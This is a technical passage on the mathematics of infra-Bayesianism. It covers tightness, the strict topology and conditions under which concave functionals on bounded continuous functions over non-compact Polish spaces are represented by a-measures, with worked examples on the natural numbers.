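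The experiments show that an agent can store and update a-measures exactly in small problems, and that it behaves like a Bayesian agent when there is only one a-measure. None of the experiments includes an agent that conditions each measure separately, so they do not isolate the benefit of weights and offsets. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time, and they leave large hypothesis classes, continuous states and multi-step decisions to future work.

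## What changes when the space is not compact

The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, with distance 1 between any two distinct numbers, form a metric space ℕ that is not compact. An agent that is certain a catastrophe will happen eventually could have a belief over ℕ about the step at which it happens. Every function on ℕ is continuous, because a sequence in ℕ converges only if it is eventually constant. The compact subsets are the finite ones.

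When the space is not compact, a sequence of probability measures may have no convergent subsequence, because probability can escape to infinity. The Riesz–Markov representation can also fail, since a positive linear functional on the bounded continuous functions that sends the constant function 1 to 1 need not be integration against a probability measure.

When X is not compact, the test functions are those in C_b(X), the space of bounded continuous functions on X. Weak-* convergence of μₙ to μ means that μₙ(f) converges to μ(f) for every f in C_b(X).

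### Mass that escapes to infinity

Let μₙ be the point mass at n. If a function f vanishes at infinity, then μₙ(f) = f(n) converges to 0. The point masses therefore converge to the zero measure when tested only against such functions. Probabilists call this vague convergence. Similarly, the measures that give probability ½ to 0 and ½ to n converge vaguely to a measure of total mass ½.

The constant function 1, which does not vanish at infinity, has expected value 1 under every μₙ, so the zero measure cannot be the weak-* limit. No other measure can be the limit either, because the function that is 1 on even numbers and 0 on odd numbers has expected values that alternate between 1 and 0. No subsequence n₁ < n₂ < … converges either, because the function that is 1 at n₂, n₄, n₆, … and 0 elsewhere has expected values that alternate between 0 and 1 along it.

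We can recover a limit by adding a point ∞ to which the numbers 0, 1, 2, … converge. The enlarged space is compact, and μₙ converges to the point mass at ∞. In the history space, the number n corresponds to the history whose only 1 is at step n, and ∞ corresponds to 000…. But a function f on ℕ extends continuously to ∞ only if f(n) has a limit, so the enlarged space has fewer continuous functions with which to test convergence.

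*Differential and Variational Approach to First Order Mean Field Games* (2025) points out that on an infinite-dimensional Banach space, the only continuous function that vanishes at infinity is zero. Every sequence of probability measures on such a space therefore converges vaguely to every measure.

### Tightness

A set Γ of probability measures is tight if for every ε > 0 there is a single compact set K with μ(K) ≥ 1 − ε for every μ in Γ. Tightness prevents mass from escaping. Yuri Prokhorov proved that on a Polish space (a space with a countable dense set and a complete metric), Γ is tight if and only if every sequence in Γ has a subsequence that converges weak-* to a probability measure.

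On ℕ, we can use a diagonal argument to prove that tightness is sufficient. Some subsequence of the measures has probabilities that converge for every number k, to limits we call p(k). For any ε > 0, tightness gives a finite set that has probability at least 1 − ε under every measure in the sequence, so the p(k) on this set add up to at least 1 − ε. Since ε is arbitrary, the sum of all the p(k) is 1. For a bounded function f, the numbers outside the finite set contribute at most ε‖f‖ to each expected value, and the finitely many terms inside it converge, so the expected values converge along the subsequence.

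The point masses μₙ are not tight, since any finite set has probability 0 under all but finitely many of them. The measures on ℕ with mean at most 10 are tight. By Markov's inequality, each gives probability less than 0.01 to the numbers above 1,000. If a catastrophe has a constant risk p per step, the distributions of the time it occurs are also tight when p ≥ 0.01, because the probability of surviving 459 steps is then less than 0.01. If p can be any positive number, the family is not tight.

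Delbaen (2022), in *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces*, expresses tightness in terms of functions. Γ is tight exactly when, for all bounded continuous functions hₙ that decrease to 0 at every point,

the least upper bound of μ(hₙ) over all μ in Γ converges to 0.

This is Daniell's condition, holding uniformly over Γ. If Γ is tight, hₙ is uniformly small on K for large n by Dini's theorem, and the rest of the space contributes at most ε‖h₁‖. For the converse on ℕ, let hₙ be 0 up to n and 1 afterwards. Its expected value is the probability of exceeding n, so the condition gives a single finite set that carries all but ε of the mass of every measure in Γ.

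### Linear functionals that are not measures

On ℕ, Dini's theorem no longer guarantees Daniell's condition, because the functions 1_{>n} decrease to 0 at every point but all have norm 1.

The counterexample by Cheridito and colleagues that we met earlier starts with a function that never reaches its least upper bound, such as f(n) = n/(n + 1). By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is a positive linear functional L with L(f) = 1 and L(g) ≤ sup g for every bounded g. Let q be the value of L on the indicator of {0, …, n}. Since f is at most n/(n + 1) on this set and at most 1 elsewhere,

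1 = L(f) ≤ q·n/(n + 1) + (1 − q).

This is possible only if q = 0. So L gives every finite set probability 0 but gives ℕ probability 1. The probabilities are finitely additive but not countably additive, because countable additivity would make the probability of ℕ equal to 0.

The dual of C_b(X) with the sup norm therefore contains more than measures. The same problem affects concave functionals.

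### A concave functional with no a-measures

On the bounded functions on ℕ, let

E(f) = liminf f(n).

E could be the valuation of an agent that expects n to exceed any number we name and otherwise assumes the worst. It is monotone, concave and 1-Lipschitz, with E(0) = 0. It even has all four properties of a lower expectation.

If the infra-Bayesian duality held here, E(f) would be the greatest lower bound of m(f) + b over all a-measures (m, b) that satisfy m(g) + b ≥ E(g) for every bounded g. But there are no such a-measures. For the function t·1_{>n} with t > 0, the inequality is

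t·m({n + 1, n + 2, …}) + b ≥ t.

Dividing by t and letting t grow gives m({n + 1, n + 2, …}) ≥ 1 for every n. But m is finite and countably additive, so these values must converge to 0 as n grows, which is a contradiction.

If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, we can only take t = 1, and letting n grow gives b ≥ 1. Some a-measures satisfy this, such as (0, 1), but all of those assign every payoff a value of at least 1, and their greatest lower bound is 1 for every f.

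E is still a minimum of linear functionals. They are the finitely additive probability measures that give every finite set probability 0.

Infra-Bayesianism's developers found this counterexample after stating the duality for Polish spaces. Their proof had used the wrong topology on the continuous functions, but the mistake does not affect compact spaces.

The missing condition is continuity from above, which requires E(fₙ) to converge to E(f) whenever functions fₙ in C_b(X) decrease at every point to a function f in C_b(X). This E fails the condition because the functions 1_{>n} decrease to 0, but E(1_{>n}) = 1 for every n. Any functional E that is a greatest lower bound of a-measures satisfies it. For every pair (m, b), E(fₙ) is at most m(fₙ) + b, which converges to m(f) + b, so the limit of E(fₙ) is at most E(f). By monotonicity, the limit is also at least E(f).

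In 2022, the developers announced a repaired duality in which this condition is also sufficient. On a Polish space, a monotone, concave, 1-Lipschitz functional E on C_b(X) with E(0) ≥ 0 is a greatest lower bound of a-measures exactly when it is continuous from above. They did not publish the 115 pages of proofs but offered them on request. We do not need them for this theorem, because it follows from published results about convex functionals.

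### The strict topology

On ℕ, the separating hyperplane in the proof of the duality may produce a measure that is only finitely additive. The fix is to give C_b(X) a topology in which only countably additive measures define continuous linear functionals.

A sequence fₙ converges strictly to f if the functions are uniformly bounded and converge to f uniformly on every compact set. For example, 1_{>n} converges strictly to 0. With this notion,

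μₙ(fₙ) converges to μ(f) whenever μₙ converges weak-* to μ and fₙ converges strictly to f.

To see this, suppose f and every fₙ take values between −r and r. The measures μₙ are tight by Prokhorov's theorem, so for each ε > 0 some compact set K has probability at least 1 − ε under every μₙ. Then μₙ(fₙ) and μₙ(f) differ by at most 2rε plus the maximum of |fₙ − f| on K.

The uniform bound is necessary. On ℕ, let fₙ(n) = n and fₙ = 0 elsewhere, and let μₙ give probability 1 − 1/n to 0 and 1/n to n. The functions converge to 0 uniformly on every finite set, and the measures converge to the point mass at 0, but μₙ(fₙ) = 1 for every n ≥ 1.

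The strict topology on ℕ comes from the weighted norms

‖f‖_w = the largest value of w(n)|f(n)|,

one for each sequence of non-negative weights w(n) that converges to 0. A linear functional L is continuous if |L(f)| ≤ C‖f‖_w for some w and some constant C. The value of L on 1_{>n} is then at most C times the largest weight beyond n, which converges to 0. So if L is positive, it satisfies Daniell's condition and comes from a measure.

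Conversely, expectation under any probability measure m on ℕ is continuous. Let Tₙ be the probability of n or more, and let w(n) = √Tₙ. For every n with Tₙ > 0,

m({n})/√Tₙ = (Tₙ − Tₙ₊₁)/√Tₙ ≤ 2(√Tₙ − √Tₙ₊₁).

The right-hand sides add up to at most 2, so |m(f)| ≤ 2‖f‖_w.

Older definitions of the strict topology use continuous weights that vanish at infinity. This works on locally compact spaces, but on an infinite-dimensional Banach space the only such weight is 0. *Differential and Variational Approach to First Order Mean Field Games* therefore allows discontinuous weights. With the resulting topology, the dual of C_b(X) is the space of finite signed measures. Jakubowski extends the linear case to spaces whose topology is finer than that of some metric, such as a separable Hilbert space with its weak topology. On these spaces, a positive linear functional on the bounded continuous functions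 is integration against a tight measure exactly when it is strictly continuous.

On a compact space, the strict topology is the sup-norm topology. On non-compact Polish spaces, no metric induces it, so a functional that is continuous along sequences might still be discontinuous. The developers of infra-Bayesianism suspected this could happen, but published results rule it out for monotone functionals.

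### The published theorems

The published theorems come mostly from mathematical finance, where convex functionals measure risk. If U is monotone and convex, then

E(f) = −U(−f)

is monotone and concave. When functions fₙ decrease to f, their negatives increase to −f. The change of sign therefore swaps continuity from above and continuity from below.

| | Concave E | Convex U |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the representation | Greatest lower bound of m(f) + b | Least upper bound of m(f) − b |
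| Condition for a representation | Continuous from above | Continuous from below |
| Condition for a minimum or maximum to exist for every f | Continuous from below | Continuous from above |

In *Lower Semicontinuity of Monotone Functionals in the Mixed Topology on C_b*, Nendel (2022) proves that a monotone functional U on C_b(X) is continuous from below exactly when it is lower semicontinuous in the mixed topology. On a Polish space, this is another name for the strict topology. U need not be convex, and the result holds whether we define semicontinuity by sequences or by neighbourhoods. If U is also convex, the separating hyperplane theorem represents it by finite, countably additive measures.

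This gives the repaired duality once the sign is changed. Every pair (m, b) in the representation of E satisfies m(0) + b ≥ E(0) ≥ 0. Since m(0) = 0, the offset b is non-negative, so the pair is an a-measure.

Delbaen proves the representation in a different way, which is easiest to follow on ℕ. The functions on ℕ that have a limit at infinity are the continuous functions on the compact space ℕ ∪ {∞}. On these functions, the duality for compact spaces represents E by pairs (m, b), but m may have mass at ∞.

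To show that pairs with little mass at ∞ are enough, fix f and ε > 0. Suppose that every pair with m({∞}) < ε values f at E(f) + δ or more, for some δ > 0. Choose c so that cε ≥ δ, and add c·1_{>k} to f. This raises the value under every other pair by at least cε, so now all pairs give at least E(f) + δ. Hence

E(f + c·1_{>k}) ≥ E(f) + δ for every k.

But on ℕ these functions decrease to f as k grows, which contradicts continuity from above.

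We can therefore make the mass at ∞ as small as we like. To remove it completely, Delbaen uses the Baire category theorem, by which countably many dense open subsets of a complete metric space have a dense intersection. That leaves functions without a limit at infinity. Any such f is the limit of a decreasing sequence of functions gₖ that equal f up to k and ‖f‖ afterwards. E and the greatest lower bound agree on each gₖ, and both are continuous from above, so they agree on f. For a general Polish space X, Delbaen embeds X in a compact metric space and removes the mass outside X similarly.

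The closest match to the infra-Bayesian theorem is in Delbaen's *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces* (2022), which covers concave functionals that satisfy E(f + c) = E(f) + c. If E is also positively homogeneous, a closed convex set of countably additive probability measures represents it. The correspondence between credal sets and lower expectations extends to Polish spaces if we add continuity from above to the four properties and replace the minimum with a greatest lower bound.

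All these theorems concern real-valued functionals on the whole of C_b(X), so they do not directly cover the version of infra-Bayesianism that restricts payoffs to [0, 1].

### What continuity from below adds

E is continuous from below if E(fₙ) converges to E(f) whenever functions fₙ in C_b(X) increase at every point to a function f in C_b(X). For concave E, this is the stronger condition. If h ≥ 0, concavity gives

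E(f + h) − E(f) ≤ E(f) − E(f − h).

If the functions h decrease to 0 and E is continuous from below, then the right-hand side converges to 0, and so does the left.

The functional E(f) = inf f(n) on ℕ is the infimum of the expected values of f under all probability measures on ℕ. It is continuous from above but not from below. The indicators of {0, …, n} increase to the constant function 1, but E is 0 on each indicator and 1 on the constant function. The infimum is not attained for f(n) = 1/(n + 1), because E(f) = 0 but f has a positive expected value under every probability measure.

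Continuity from below guarantees that the representing set is nearly compact. Suppose E(0) = 0, and let c(m) again be the lowest offset with which a measure m can appear in the representation. In its concave form, Delbaen's theorem states that E is continuous from below if and only if

the set of measures m with c(m) ≤ β is weak-* compact for every β.

The main step in one direction is to show that these measures are tight. If they were not, there would be a δ > 0, measures mₙ with c(mₙ) ≤ β, and functions hₙ that decrease to 0 with mₙ(hₙ) ≥ δ. Choose k so large that kδ ≥ β + 1. Then

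E(−khₙ) ≤ −k·mₙ(hₙ) + β ≤ −1.

But −khₙ increases to 0 and E(0) = 0, so E is not continuous from below.

The whole set of measures need not be tight, because their offsets can grow. For example, let E(f) be the greatest lower bound of f(n) + n/10 over all integers n ≥ 0. This uses every point mass, but the measures with offset at most β have mean at most 10β. If f lies between −1 and 1, its values at n > 20 cannot affect E(f), because f(n) + n/10 is then greater than 1 and f(0) is at most 1. If f lies between −10 and 10, the cut-off rises to 200.

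More generally, Nendel shows that a monotone functional E is continuous from above and below exactly when compact sets almost determine its values. For every f, every bound r and every ε > 0, there must be a compact set K and a δ > 0 such that changing f by at most δ on K and by at most r elsewhere changes E(f) by at most ε. For the lower expectation over all measures with mean at most 10, changing the payoffs above 1,000 by at most 1 changes the value by less than 0.01. An early infra-Bayesian definition for Polish spaces assumed a condition of this kind, but required that K not depend on r. The example with offsets n/10 violates that version.

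If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, the bound on offsets no longer guarantees tightness. Take the a-measure (δ₀, 0) together with the pairs (δₙ, 1 − 1/n) for n ≥ 1, where δₙ is the point mass at n. All offsets are below 1, but the point masses are not tight. The pair (δₙ, 1 − 1/n) values every payoff at 1 − 1/n or more, so it can lower the minimum by at most 1/n. The functional is therefore continuous from below on payoffs in this range. It is not continuous from below on unrestricted payoffs, because a large enough loss at distant points lets these pairs lower the minimum by an amount that does not tend to 0 as n grows.

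Delbaen proves that a functional that is continuous from above is also continuous from below exactly when a worst case always exists, meaning that for every f, some pair (m, b) attains the greatest lower bound.

A similar condition applies to families of beliefs. Nendel shows that convex functionals Uᵢ whose values on constants are suitably bounded share the same compact sets exactly when Uᵢ(hₙ) − Uᵢ(0) converges to 0 uniformly in i for every sequence hₙ that decreases to 0. This generalises tightness from sets of measures to sets of functionals. The infra-Bayesian developers announced a corresponding version of Prokhorov's theorem, in which shared compact sets let us extract convergent subsequences of beliefs.

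Requiring finite values for unbounded utilities is a much stronger condition. Delbaen shows that a monotone convex functional that is finite on all continuous functions, including unbounded ones, depends only on a function's values on one compact set. The same holds for concave functionals. In the linear case on ℕ, if a probability measure m gives positive probability to infinitely many numbers, the function that equals 1/m({n}) at each of them and 0 elsewhere has an infinite expected value, so m must have finite support.

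### Sequences and directed families

The infra-Bayesian version of continuity from above, called Antiscott continuity, uses directed families instead of sequences. A family D of functions is directed downwards if any two members have a third below both. E is Antiscott-continuous if, whenever such a family D has infimum f, the infimum of E over D is E(f). The name refers to the Scott topology of theoretical computer science, which treats increasing families in the same way.

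On a Polish space, this condition is equivalent to continuity from above, provided the infimum is pointwise. It implies continuity from above because every decreasing sequence is a directed family. For the converse, Dini's theorem also holds for directed families, so the members of D converge to f uniformly on compact sets. The members below any fixed member are also uniformly bounded, so they converge in the strict topology. *Set risk measures* (2024) uses this argument for a different representation theorem. By Nendel's theorem, continuity from above along sequences makes E upper semicontinuous in the strict topology, so the infimum of E over D is at most E(f). It is also at least E(f), because E is monotone.

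A pointwise infimum can differ from the greatest lower bound among continuous functions. On the unit interval, the ramps max(0, 1 − kx) all equal 1 at x = 0 and converge to 0 everywhere else as k grows. The largest continuous function below all of them is 0. If we used this as the infimum in the definition, the point mass at 0 would not satisfy it, because the integral of every ramp against that measure is 1. The published definition is ambiguous between the two infima, but the theorem is true only for the pointwise one.

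On spaces that are not Polish, sequences may not be enough. An example is the set of countable ordinals, an uncountable ordered set in which every element has countably many predecessors. In its order topology, every continuous real-valued function f is constant from some element onwards. Let L(f) be this final value. If continuous functions fₙ decrease pointwise to 0, they are all constant beyond some common element, so L(fₙ) converges to 0. But the indicator functions of the sets {x : x > α}, as α ranges over the countable ordinals, form a directed family that decreases pointwise to 0, and L equals 1 on each of them.

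### Checking a proposed functional

On a compact space, both continuity conditions hold automatically. By Dini's theorem, monotone convergence to a continuous limit is uniform, and a 1-Lipschitz functional preserves uniform limits. Continuity does not even require the Lipschitz condition. If g is within ε of f, then E(g) lies between E(f − ε) and E(f + ε), and both bounds converge to E(f) as ε → 0 because a ↦ E(f + a) is concave on the real line and therefore continuous.

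For a functional E on C_b(X), where X is a Polish space, we can proceed as follows:

1. Check that E is monotone, concave and 1-Lipschitz, with E(0) ≥ 0. If X is compact, these properties are enough for the duality.
2. Check whether E(−hₙ) converges to E(0) for all functions hₙ in C_b(X) that decrease to 0. If so, E is continuous from above and below, a set of a-measures represents it, and a worst case exists for every f.
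3. If not, check continuity from above at every f. If it holds, a set of a-measures still represents E, but for some f there is no worst case.
4. If continuity from above fails, no set of a-measures represents E.

On ℕ, the functions t·1_{>n} are enough for these tests. In step 2, we check that E(−t·1_{>n}) converges to E(0) for every t > 0, and in step 3, we check that E(f + t·1_{>n}) converges to E(f) for every f and t.

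Step 2 tests continuity from below at only one function because, as Cheridito and colleagues showed, continuity there implies continuity at all others. The weaker condition in step 3 can hold at one function and fail at another, contrary to a remark by Delbaen. For example, let E(f) be the smaller of f(0) and liminf f(n). Then E is continuous from above at 0, because E(fₙ) ≤ fₙ(0). But if f is 1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere, then E(f + 1_{>n}) = 1 for every n ≥ 0, while E(f) = 0. The recovery formula still returns a set of a-measures, but its only minimal point is the point mass at 0, and the integral of f against it is f(0) = 1 instead of E(f) = 0.

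The table applies the procedure to the examples on ℕ.

| E(f) | Continuous from above | Continuous from below | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation over measures with mean at most 10 | Yes | Yes | A tight credal set |
| inf of f(n) + n/10 | Yes | Yes | Point masses with growing offsets |
| inf f(n) | Yes | No | All probability measures |
| Smaller of f(0) and liminf f(n) | No | No | None |
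| liminf f(n) | No | No | None |

When a functional fails step 3, we can sometimes change the space instead of the functional. For functions f that have a limit at infinity, liminf f(n) is the value of f at ∞, so it is the expectation under a point mass at ∞ on the compact space ℕ ∪ {∞}.
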